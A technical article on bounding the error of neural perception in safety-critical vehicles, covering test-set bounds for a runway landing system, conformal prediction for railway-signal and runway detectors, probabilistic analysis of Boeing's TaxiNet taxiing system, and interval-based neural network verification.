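For 100 networks and 10,000 images, the margin is a modest 2.4 percentage points. It is far larger if the developers have no separate test set and use the training images to bound the error. Training then counts as a choice among all the networks that the weights could represent. One million weights of 32 bits each can represent 2^32,000,000 networks, so ln k is about 22 million. With 10,000 images the margin is about 3,300 percentage points, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Reducing it to 1.9 points would take 32 billion images.

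Such a bound is loose because it allows for the worst network that training could have produced, including one that memorised all its training data. Researchers have tightened it by showing that a trained network is simpler than its number of weights suggests, for instance because it can be compressed, but the results were still weak in 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound that guaranteed an accuracy above 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for a network that scored 65 per cent on held-out images. They recommend obtaining the error figure from a large test set and using bounds based on network size only to help detect memorisation.

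### From image errors to a failure rate

The landing system estimates quantities rather than giving right or wrong answers, so Balduzzi and colleagues did not use Hoeffding's inequality. They divided each error by the uncertainty the network predicted for it and assumed the results followed a normal distribution. This let them bound the mean and spread of the errors.

In their worked example, they assumed that a test on a million images would give the same means and spreads as they had measured on their validation images. The average error in each of the six quantities would then be known to within 0.03 of the predicted uncertainty, with at most a 1 in 10 million chance that any of the bounds was wrong. They estimate that collecting the images at six frames a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label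 them.

The example also leaves out one runway where the network's errors were clearly biased, probably because there was too little training data for that runway. Excluding it made the later calculations easier, but the resulting bounds do not apply to other runways where the network has the same problem. The example further assumes that the errors are normally distributed. A normal distribution fitted the measured errors well in the middle but less well at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are.

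The study proposed combining these bounds with a conventional safety assessment to estimate a system failure rate from image errors. If the system lands the aircraft by itself, undetected guidance errors could fly it into the ground, so the guidance function needs assurance level A, the strictest. If the system only assists a pilot, the function needs level C. A fault tree then breaks each failure down into causes. For example, the system can lose guidance if the network misses the runway in several consecutive images. Engineers calculate how errors in the six quantities affect the estimated position, then simulate many random approaches to measure how much error remains after filtering.

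The filter assumes that the network's errors average zero and that each is independent of the last. In the worked example, the bounds rule out an average of zero for four of the six quantities. These biases are small, at most about 0.3 times the predicted uncertainty, but averaging successive measurements, as the filter does, reduces random noise and not constant bias.

It is also unsafe to assume that errors are independent. Cima and colleagues expect isolated errors when a tiny change in the image would correct the network, and long sequences of errors when the aircraft is somewhere the training data covered poorly. They therefore want developers to check average errors separately in different parts of the operating conditions. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and had data for about 700 of them. Most of the empty cells were positions where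 flying would be dangerous, and the team concluded that its data were not complete enough. The study therefore set out a method for reaching a failure rate but did not establish a failure rate for certification.

### Conformal prediction for a bounding box

A low average error does not tell the next piece of software how far to trust a particular box. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to widen predictions until they contain the truth at a chosen rate. For a detector, it works as follows:

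1. **Score.** Measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on each of its four sides, and keep the largest distance. Suppose the predicted box runs from 100 to 120 pixels across and 50 to 90 down, while the true one runs from 97 to 121 and 48 to 91. The true box extends 3, 1, 2 and 1 pixels further, so the score is 3.
2. **Calibration set.** Calculate this score for n detected objects that played no part in training, for example 999.
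3. **Quantile.** Sort the scores. For an error target α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and a 10 per cent target, that is 1,000 × 0.9, or the 900th smallest.
4. **Enlarged box.** Add that many pixels to every side of each new box. If the 900th score is 6, a predicted box from 100 to 120 becomes one from 94 to 126.

The proof ranks the new object's unknown score together with the 999 known ones. If nothing distinguishes the new object from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the enlarged box contains the whole object. The argument holds for any network and any distribution of errors, but a poor detector gets a larger margin.

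Developers can also express the margin as a share of the box's width and height, so that nearby objects get a larger margin in pixels than distant ones. They can also calculate a separate margin for each side. Each side may then fail only 2.5 per cent of the time, which keeps the chance that any of the four fails to at most 10 per cent. Each margin is the 975th smallest score for its side. This usually makes the boxes larger than necessary, because the sides often fail together.

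### Railway signals and runways

French high-speed lines send signals to a display in the driver's cab, but equipping the whole network that way would cost too much. On secondary lines, drivers still have to watch for lights beside the track. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), several of whom work with the national railway SNCF, studied whether a detector could help. They took 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines and labelled the signals by hand, then used 700 images for calibration and 395 for testing.

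Before they added a margin, only 10.6 per cent of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. A box can be very accurate and still cut off a pixel or two on one side. With a 90 per cent target, a margin in pixels raised the figure to 92.1 per cent and a proportional margin raised it to 89.4 per cent. The proportional margin added 22 per cent of the box's width on the left, 21 per cent on the right, 37 per cent of its height at the top and 21 per cent at the bottom. The area therefore grew by a factor of

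(1 + 0.22 + 0.21) × (1 + 0.37 + 0.21) = 2.26.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a larger study that followed the same year, used 3,414 images from 41 railway lines. It compared three detectors, testing two of them both with and without extra training on railway images.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Airbus that applied conformal prediction to a landing system much like Daedalean's. The detector crops the image around the runway, and a later stage looks for the runway's corners in the crop. The position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners visible, so the crop has to contain the whole runway. Two detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on the usual test of average precision,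 which requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap sufficiently. When the predicted box also had to enclose the runway completely, they scored 0.8 and 1.3. Adding conformal margins to the boxes raised those scores to between 52.7 and 56.9.

| Study | Target | Detected objects fully covered | Growth in box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals on 25 lines | 90% | 89–92% | 1.50 |
| Signals on 41 lines | 90% | 92–100% | 1.33–1.96 |
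| Runways | 70% | 74–77% | 1.11–1.16 |

Growth here is the square root of the factor by which a box's area increases, so a value of 1.5 means the box becomes about one and a half times as wide and as high. This measure is described in the 41-line study as a ratio of areas, but the formula takes the square root of that ratio.

The runway boxes grew least, by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, partly because their target was much easier. Even after enlargement, about a quarter of the detected runways extended beyond their boxes. The test images include real and computer-generated views, so a coverage rate for the whole set does not measure how often a box would contain a real runway.

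### Signals the detector misses

All these percentages refer to objects that the detector found. To calculate a score, the developers must pair each true box with a predicted one, and an object without a partner has no score. If a detector finds 80 per cent of signals and its enlarged boxes contain 90 per cent of those, it covers

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

of all signals. A predicted box that overlaps the true one too little also counts as a miss, so some of the worst position errors never enter the calculation. In operation, moreover, the software has no labels to tell it which boxes surround real signals.

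Calculating margins only from the signals a detector finds can make a worse detector look better. In the 41-line study, YOLOv5 needed the smallest margins because it detected few signals and placed the boxes around them accurately. When Andéol and colleagues also counted missed signals, YOLOv5 needed by far the largest margins.

They counted them with conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022. Developers first choose a loss for each image, such as the share of its signals that the boxes fail to cover completely. The loss must have a maximum B and must never rise as the boxes grow. If R(λ) is the average loss over n calibration images with margin λ, the method selects the smallest λ for which

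n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra term allows for the next image having the maximum loss. With 999 images, a maximum loss of 1 and a 10 per cent target, the average calibration loss must be at most 99/999, or 9.91 per cent. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 10 per cent.

Andéol and colleagues compared three requirements. The strictest was that, in 90 per cent of images, the boxes completely cover at least 75 per cent of the signals. The other two limited the average share of signals not fully covered, or the average share of each signal's area left uncovered, to 10 per cent. The table shows how much the boxes grew, on the same scale as before.

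| Detector | 75% of signals in 90% of images | Average share of signals | Average share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet | 9.7–9.8 | 2.5–3.2 | 1.6 |
| DETR, with railway training | 7.7–10.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 2.1–2.2 |
| YOLOv5, with railway training | 22.8–26.0 | 13.1–13.9 | 12.3–13.2 |
| DETR or YOLOv5, without it | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The guarantee in the last row is impossible because the detectors produced no boxes in too many images that contained signals. When there is no box to enlarge, the loss stays at 1 whatever the margin. A lower detection threshold would produce more boxes, but none of these guarantees limits the false detections it would add.

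If the detector finds one signal and misses another, the method can enlarge the box around the first until it covers the second. The larger box satisfies the formula, though the detector still hasn't found the missed signal. This enlargement also explains why the strictest requirement produces enormous boxes, which Andéol and colleagues call unusable in practice. The requirement based on area gives boxes of reasonable size, but they may leave out the part that software needs to read a signal's colour.

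The formula also assigns a loss of zero to images without signals. If slightly more than 90 per cent of the calibration images contained no signal, a detector that never found one would meet the 10 per cent target. An assessor should therefore ask for the average loss over images that contain signals.

### An average over cases

A 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all images, so the chance that a particular box contains its object can be higher or lower. If a tenth of the images come from night journeys, coverage of 95 per cent by day and 45 per cent at night averages 90 per cent, but a driver who works only at night would get 45 per cent coverage.

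Developers can calibrate on day and night images separately. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs its own data. Dividing images by five levels of light, five kinds of weather and five ranges of distance gives 125 groups, which at 999 examples each would need about 125,000 examples. The vehicle must also recognise which group an image belongs to while it is moving. Dividing the groups more finely can't produce a guarantee for each individual image, because statisticians have proved that no method can do so without further assumptions unless its margins are uselessly wide.

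Error margins can fit each image better if the network predicts its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes such a network, which locates the corners and markings of a runway. If developers divide each calibration error by the predicted uncertainty, the margin widens on images where that uncertainty is high. The guarantee still holds only on average, and the margin is narrow when the network is wrong but predicts low uncertainty. Margins can also depend on the vehicle's state, as in some proofs of automated landing.

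The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With 999 examples and a 10 per cent target, the true coverage from one set typically differs from 90 per cent by about a percentage point, and has a 5 per cent chance of being below about 88.4 per cent. In the 41-line study, one detector covered the required share of signals in 87 per cent of test images instead of 90. Developers who want 95 per cent confidence that their own calibration set delivers 90 per cent coverage can use roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. This makes the boxes slightly larger and requires the examples to be independent, which is a stronger condition than conformal prediction needs.

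### When operation differs from calibration

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example must not change their joint probability. If every calibration image was taken in summer and the new one in a snowstorm, the new image's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Hoeffding's bound has the same weakness, because it applies only to images from the same source as the test set.

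A simple calculation shows how much damage distribution shift can do. Let a share s of the images in operation be of a kind that never appeared in testing, while the rest resemble the test images. If the network could fail on every unfamiliar image, the best available limit is

operational error ≤ (1 − s) × tested error bound + s.

With s = 1 per cent, the limit can't fall below 1 per cent, even with no errors on a billion test images. For the enlarged boxes, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 0.99 × 90, or 89.1 per cent. A small shift therefore matters little for the 10 per cent targets in the railway studies but would far exceed the very low error rates that certification requires.

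The way frames were selected for the railway data introduces a shift of this kind. Andéol and colleagues ran an existing detector over the videos and kept the frames in which it detected something, even with low confidence. They labelled every visible signal in those frames by hand. A signal the detector missed completely could enter the data only if the detector found something else in the same frame. The signals that are hardest to detect are therefore probably underrepresented, and miss rates on real journeys could be higher than in these data.

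If developers know how operating conditions differ from the calibration data, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble those conditions. Suppose only 20 of 999 examples show night scenes, but half of all journeys take place at night. Each night example then counts about 49 times as much as a day example, and the whole set carries roughly as much information as 78 equally weighted examples. Weighting can't help if there are no night examples. Developers also have to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates weaken the guarantee.

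Another repair adjusts the margin during operation. For a target failure rate of 10 per cent, the system widens the margin by 0.9 pixels after each failure and narrows it by 0.1 pixels after each success. The margin settles only when there are nine successes for every failure, so if the errors are limited in size, the long-run failure rate approaches 10 per cent even if conditions change. But the system has to learn the true position of each object soon after detecting it. A train might get this from an accurate map of signals, but a car has no such record of pedestrians. The method also widens the margin only after a failure.

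Zouzou and colleagues mention networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the image changes slightly. Developers can use that limit to widen the margin to cover any image change up to a stated size. This suits small disturbances, including deliberate ones, but not snow over a signal, which changes many pixels by a large amount. A vehicle can also check for unfamiliar images, as Daedalean's system does, though that check also produces errors.

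### Successive frames

Video frames violate the assumptions in a different way, because errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. Balduzzi and colleagues measure the dependence with the integrated autocorrelation time,

τ = 1 + 2 × (sum of the correlations between errors 1, 2, 3, … frames apart).

n frames carry roughly as much information as n/τ independent ones. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring frames, 0.81 two frames apart and so on, τ is 19. A test on 10,000 frames is then equivalent to one on about 526 independent images, and the Hoeffding margin grows from 1.9 to 8.1 percentage points.

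Researchers usually discard most video frames to prevent near-duplicates. Andéol and colleagues kept frames at least three seconds apart in their study of 25 railway lines and at least five seconds apart in their larger study. But the remaining images from one line still share a camera, a season and a style of signal.

A safer method is to treat a whole approach or journey as one example. If each approach keeps the runway in view for two minutes, the million images in the landing study would come from about 1,400 approaches. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average error rate of each approach, provided the approaches are independent and equally long. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the margin is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 0.19 if every frame counted separately. The network was biased on the runway that Balduzzi and colleagues excluded, which suggests that even approaches are not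 independent. A developer who wants a guarantee for new runways would have to treat each runway as one example.

Conformal prediction could likewise give each railway line a single score, such as the margin needed to contain every detected signal on it. The guarantee would then apply to a new line as a whole, which is closer to what a train operator needs. With 41 lines, however, the lowest error target that gives a finite margin is 1 in 42, or 2.4 per cent, and at that target the margin would be the one required by the worst line.

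### How low the error target can go

The same limit applies to individual objects. With n calibration examples, the lowest usable target is 1/(n + 1), because any lower target would require a score beyond the largest one in the set. A target of 0.1 per cent therefore needs 999 examples. A target of one in a million needs 999,999 independent examples, and the margin then equals the largest error among them, so one mislabelled box could set the margin for the whole fleet. Using separate margins for the four sides would take about four million examples.

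Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to achieve sufficiently low risk levels. They suggest larger data sets, better detectors and conformal methods designed for the task. They also question whether a box must always contain the whole object, since a looser requirement would make lower error targets more practical. For a runway crop, whether a looser requirement is acceptable would depend on how well the next stage works when a corner of the runway is missing.

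## Boeing's TaxiNet and the probability of leaving the taxiway

A conformal margin limits how far a box may be from the truth, but the harm an error does depends on how the vehicle responds. When an aircraft steers on a wrong estimate, its position and camera view change, which may make the next error more or less likely. Several research groups have studied this closed loop using TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway.

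### Steering by camera

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. A network of 24 layers estimates two quantities from each image: the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then converts both into a steering command. In the simulated version that Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, describe, a Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres a second and the steering angle in degrees is

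−0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated distance in metres and θ the estimated heading in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees further away from it, the controller steers back by 3.7 + 4.4 = 8.1 degrees.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of TaxiNet against this requirement with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system fails. They ran it on a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane for 30 seconds at a time, varying the starting position, time of day, clouds and rain. Some runs began up to 8 metres off the line, so the aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and stay there.

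It did so in only 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers repeated the failed runs and gave the controller the true position and heading, every run passed, so the network had caused all the failures.

Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crossed it and interrupted its markings. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, which was puzzling because the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at that time of day. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

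Retraining TaxiNet on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions, raised the pass rate to 82 per cent and cut runway departures to 3.9 per cent. Spreading the conditions more evenly cut departures to 0.6 per cent. A third version, trained on extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway, passed 86 per cent of runs, but it still strayed several metres at the intersection and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

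Simulation is a good way to find failures, but estimating the probability of rare ones takes a long time. Sivaramakrishnan's team needed 381 runs, which took two hours, to estimate a probability to within 10 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. Estimating it to within 0.1 points would take 3.8 million runs, or about 2.3 years at the same pace.

### A table in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoided simulating images by replacing the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had earlier used such tables to calculate how likely a whole system is to meet its specification.

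Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. The researchers called a heading "straight" if it was within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line, and "left" or "right" if it was between that and 35 degrees. In 7,035 images the aircraft was heading straight. The network estimated straight for 4,748 of them, left for 2,139 and right for 148. Dividing by 7,035 gives the first row of the table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

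| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network leans heavily to the left. It reads almost a third of straight headings as left, and the controller responds by steering right.

A similar table covers position, dividing the 16 metres of usable width into five bands of 3.2 metres. The model simplifies the controller to three commands (left, straight and right) and moves the aircraft by at most one band at a time. For example, if an aircraft in the centre band is heading straight and turns right, it moves one band to the right and is then heading right.

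The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another that depend only on the present state. PRISM, a model-checking program, calculates the probability of reaching a bad state, such as being off the taxiway, within a given number of moves. The answer is exact for the model, and the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation because the model includes the network only as a table.

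### From the table to a probability

The same group's companion study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes a coarser model with three bands, which is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. It turns right needlessly if the network gets the position right but reads the heading as left, or if it places the aircraft too far left and doesn't read the heading as right. The probability is

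0.962 × 0.304 + 0.002 × 0.979 = 0.294.

The aircraft is now in the right-hand band, heading right. If the controller commands "straight", it will continue off the taxiway. This happens if the network estimates "centre, heading straight" or "right-hand band, heading left", which has a probability of

0.398 × 0.377 + 0.602 × 0.107 = 0.214.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 6.3 per cent chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway by this route in two moves. The model checker adds up the probabilities of all such routes.

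With five bands, the aircraft needs at least three moves to leave. Running the model that Păsăreanu's group published gives the following approximate probabilities. The last column includes a runtime check that rejects some images:

| Moves | Leaves the taxiway | With the runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% |

These figures depend on measured frequencies, so they have a margin of error too. For the 2,139 straight headings that the network read as left, the 95 per cent interval is

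0.304 ± 1.96 × √(0.304 × 0.696 / 7,035) = 0.304 ± 0.011.

For the 148 it classified as right, the interval is 0.021 ± 0.003. This interval is narrower in absolute terms but much wider relative to the estimate, and relative errors are what matter when a calculation multiplies several probabilities.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate how the uncertainty affects the probability for the whole system. One way is to find the highest and lowest results that values inside the confidence intervals could produce. All the intervals must then contain the true values at once. With three heading rows and five position rows, each interval needs about 99.4 per cent confidence to give 95 per cent overall. At that level, the uncertainty in the first heading row alone gives a range of about 6.0 to 6.6 per cent around the 6.3 per cent in the three-band example. Including the other rows would widen the range.

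The table contains a zero because the network never read a left heading as right, and the model therefore treats that error as impossible. But only 4,073 images showed an aircraft heading left or right, so by the 3/n rule the upper limit on that error rate can't be below 0.07 per cent. This uncertainty hardly affects a result of 21 per cent, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to demonstrate a rate of one in a million.

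All these intervals also assume that the images are independent. If the images come from continuous taxi runs and are as closely correlated as the video frames in the earlier example, the intervals should be over four times as wide.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu's group derived the runtime check by analysing the network itself. The check passes 82.1 per cent of images, and the network's estimates are more reliable on those images. In the model, the system discards an image that fails and takes another. This roughly halves the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves and cuts the probability of leaving it within 29 moves by a third.

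The benefit depends on images failing independently. If they do, three in a row fail with probability 0.179³, or 0.6 per cent. But if the aircraft's shadow caused the first failure, the shadow will still be there a fraction of a second later, and the next image is likely to fail too. The aircraft would then have to stop, or continue without an estimate, much more often than the model predicts.

The companion study takes a stricter approach that needs no error probabilities. It assumes the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and identifies which sequences of estimates are safe regardless. This is possible because the aircraft's movement depends only on the commands. If it starts in the centre, heading straight, and every estimate leads to the command "straight", it will stay on the taxiway however wrong those estimates are. A monitor follows the sequence and stops the system at the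 first estimate that could lead to an unsafe position. For three bands, the monitor needs only seven states.

The guarantee therefore holds in any lighting, provided that the model of the aircraft's movement is correct and the starting position is known. However, the monitor often stops the aircraft. As the journey gets longer, the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

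The same analysis also produces perception requirements, which have been hard to write. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, it has to turn left, so the network must output one of the three estimates, out of nine, that lead to that command. One of the three, "centre, heading right", is wrong but harmless. A tester can check this requirement on individual labelled images. According to the companion study, the group's industry partner was using such requirements to help specify the network.

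### Errors too small for the table

The tables treat every heading within 11.7 degrees of the centre line as the same, so an error inside that range doesn't count. The steering formula in the simulated version shows why this matters. Suppose the network always estimates the heading 2.5 degrees too high but gets the position right. The aircraft settles where the two terms cancel, at

0.44 × 2.5 / 0.74 = 1.5 metres

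from the centre line, which is Boeing's limit. With a constant error of 11 degrees, it settles 6.5 metres away, close to the edge. The true and estimated headings would both count as straight, so the network could have a perfect heading table throughout.

The choice of bands also affects the result, even with the same network. In the three-band model, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves 13 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent in the five-band model. Wider bands take longer to cross, which may explain part of the gap, but neither model specifies how long a move lasts, so an assessor can't convert either figure into a failure rate per hour.

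*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses generated images instead of a table, gives the sideways speed as v sin θ. At 5 metres a second and a heading of 23 degrees, that is about 2 metres a second, so the aircraft would cross a 3.2-metre band in roughly 1.6 seconds. A camera would normally take many images in that time, but the model uses only one estimate per move. If the errors were independent, many of them would cancel out before the aircraft had gone far, but persistent errors would not.

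The separate tables for position and heading add another simplification by treating errors in the two as independent. They also treat the network's heading estimates as equally accurate in every band. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) instead starts from the observation that perception error varies considerably with the vehicle's state.

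### When glare lasts

The Markov chain draws a new estimate at every move, without regard to whether the last one was wrong. The heading table is enough to show what this leaves out. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and the network always places it in the centre band. If it reads the heading as left, with probability 0.304, the aircraft turns right. It is now heading right. If the network reads left again, with probability 0.107, the aircraft turns further right and exceeds 35 degrees, which the model also counts as a failure. The probability of both errors is

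0.304 × 0.107 = 3.3 per cent.

Now suppose that in one taxi run in ten, glare from a low sun lasts the whole run and always makes the network read left. This is compatible with the table, since both probabilities are above 0.10. Every run with glare fails in two moves, so at least 10 per cent of all runs fail, three times as many as the model predicts. The table is the same in both cases because it records how often each error occurs, not which errors occur together.

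Persistence can also make the model overestimate the risk over a long run. The model gives every aircraft a new chance of error at each move, but most of the errors may occur in the few runs with glare.

The VerifAI study shows the same problem with errors clustered by location, in this case at a runway intersection. The errors occurred along about 150 metres (7.5 per cent) of a 2,000-metre stretch. A table built from the whole stretch would spread them evenly along it, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second would encounter them all within 30 seconds.

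### Bright and dark taxiways

If a lasting condition causes the errors, one remedy is to measure the network's accuracy separately under each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network put the heading in the right category for 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. Among dark images in which the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network classified 621 as "centred, heading left" and 499 correctly.

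The method uses a Markov chain for each condition and defines a scenario as 20 steps in one kind of light. For each scenario, it calculates once, for every starting state, the probability of failing and the probability of ending in each other state. To get the probability of failure over two joined scenarios, it adds the probability of failing in the first to the probability of surviving the first and then failing in the second from wherever the aircraft ended up.

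The table gives the probability of failure in two scenarios, where failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The aircraft starts centred and heading straight with at least 90 per cent probability, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
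| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of pooling all the images into one table, as the 2023 analysis did. The pooled figure of 30.7 per cent is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for the model in the dark. An operator could use the separate results to allow the system only in good light, if it can reliably tell when the light is good.

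Nobody knows the sequence of lighting in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a limit that holds for any order. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε, and the aircraft always ends it in a condition from which the next also fails with probability at most ε, then the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright scenarios alone, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a probability of leaving the taxiway of at most 9.6 per cent over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306 and the limit rises to 97 per cent, which is valid but of little use to an operator.

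The method was more informative for a simulated model racing car that steers by lidar. The car failed in up to 6.9 per cent of cases over four right-hand bends and up to 33.8 per cent over four left-hand bends, so its developers would know which bends to work on. Watson and colleagues say that these high-level models are better at revealing trends than at giving exact probabilities.

Dividing the images into scenarios weakens the assumption of independence but does not remove it. Within a scenario, the model still draws a new estimate at each step, so it treats the errors caused by a five-second shadow as independent. An expert must also identify the conditions and supply images of each. The "bright" scenario includes the clear afternoons when the aircraft's shadow confused the earlier version of TaxiNet. The study also treats the measured frequencies as exact, so it omits the confidence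 intervals of the 2023 analysis.

### One guarantee inside another

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, also replace each probability in the table with a confidence interval, and they ask whether the table still applies somewhere new. The model checker uses the least favourable values within those intervals. The result is a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. For example, an assessor might be 95 per cent confident that at least 69 per cent of runs succeed. The confidence level accounts for chance in collecting the data, and the success probability accounts for chance during a run.

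To check whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment, developers collect labelled data there and use Bayesian statistics to calculate a posterior distribution over the error probabilities. If a fraction 1 − γ of that distribution lies inside the old intervals, they can have confidence 1 − γ that the guarantee still applies.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, neither of them TaxiNet. In the first, an agent moves across a 12-by-12 area towards a target whose position it estimates with random error. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the far corner, the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 69 per cent with α = 0.05. All the test runs in the unchanged environment succeeded, so the guarantee held but was very conservative.

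The check on new data separated the changed environments from the unchanged ones. In four tests without any change, the confidence that the old model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a constant error added to the estimates, it was zero. But those errors were large and had cut the true success rate to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent. The team left out smaller changes because it could not establish whether they fell outside the model. The results don't show whether the check would detect a change that causes one extra failure in a thousand runs, the kind that matters for certification.

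The second task was closer to TaxiNet because it used images. A network used noisy pictures to estimate a car's position in a valley, and a controller had to drive the car up the hill. The method guaranteed success in 99.91 per cent of runs from two starting points, but at both points the car was already near the top and moving fast.

The guaranteed success rate also depends heavily on tile size. For the first task, it was 3.6 per cent with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5 per cent with 0.75-unit tiles and 99.98 per cent with 0.5-unit tiles. (The 69 per cent figure above also used 0.5-unit tiles, so some other setting must have differed.) To be safe, the model must allow every move that is possible from anywhere in a tile, including many that the real system would never make. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that such spurious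 moves often accompany pessimistic results. Smaller tiles reduce them but need more data, because each tile requires its own estimates.

The confidence figure for the new environment is weaker than it looks. The study reports the median across tiles because tiles with little data would otherwise lower the result. Half the tiles may therefore match the old model less well than the reported figure suggests, and the aircraft or car may spend most of its time in those tiles. The guarantee also holds only if all the relevant tiles match. If 20 tiles each match independently with probability 0.7, the probability that all of them match is 0.7²⁰, or 0.08 per cent.

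## Emergency braking and automated landing with proofs that include the camera

The TaxiNet models replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates and treated each error as independent of the last. Other researchers keep the network in the calculation and try to prove that no sequence of images from a stated set can lead to a crash. If the set includes images with a low sun, the proof covers both momentary glare and glare that lasts the whole journey, but describing the set is difficult.

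### How a verifier bounds a network

A neural network verifier calculates limits on a network's output for a whole set of inputs at once. Its simplest method, interval propagation, carries a range through the network in place of each number. Consider a toy network that converts the brightness x of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, into a braking command y. Its two neurons, a and b, output zero whenever their sums are negative:

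a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b

If x ranges from 0 to 1, then a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. Combining the smallest a with the largest b gives −1, and the opposite combination gives 2, so the verifier's range for y is −1 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1. Interval propagation gives a wider range because it doesn't account for b being large only when a is also large. Its range can be too wide but never too narrow, so any limit that holds for the range also holds for the network.

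Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The range above is too wide to prove it, but the verifier can divide the input range into quarters and bound y in each one. For x between 0.75 and 1, a lies between 1.5 and 2, b between 0.5 and 1, and y between 0.5 and 1.5. In the other three quarters, y also stays at or below 1.5, which completes the proof.

Better verifiers need fewer pieces because they track formulas as well as ranges. Above x = 0.5 both neurons are active, so y = 2x − (2x − 1), which simplifies to exactly 1. A verifier can also get exact answers by treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases for every neuron that could be either. With 100 such neurons there may be 2^100 cases, so practical tools start with approximate bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

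### Why pixel noise does not cover fog or dusk

Much early work on verifying image networks started from one photograph and let every pixel change by a small amount. Like the limits on image changes mentioned for runway detectors, these proofs cover slight noise but not most of the ways real scenes vary.

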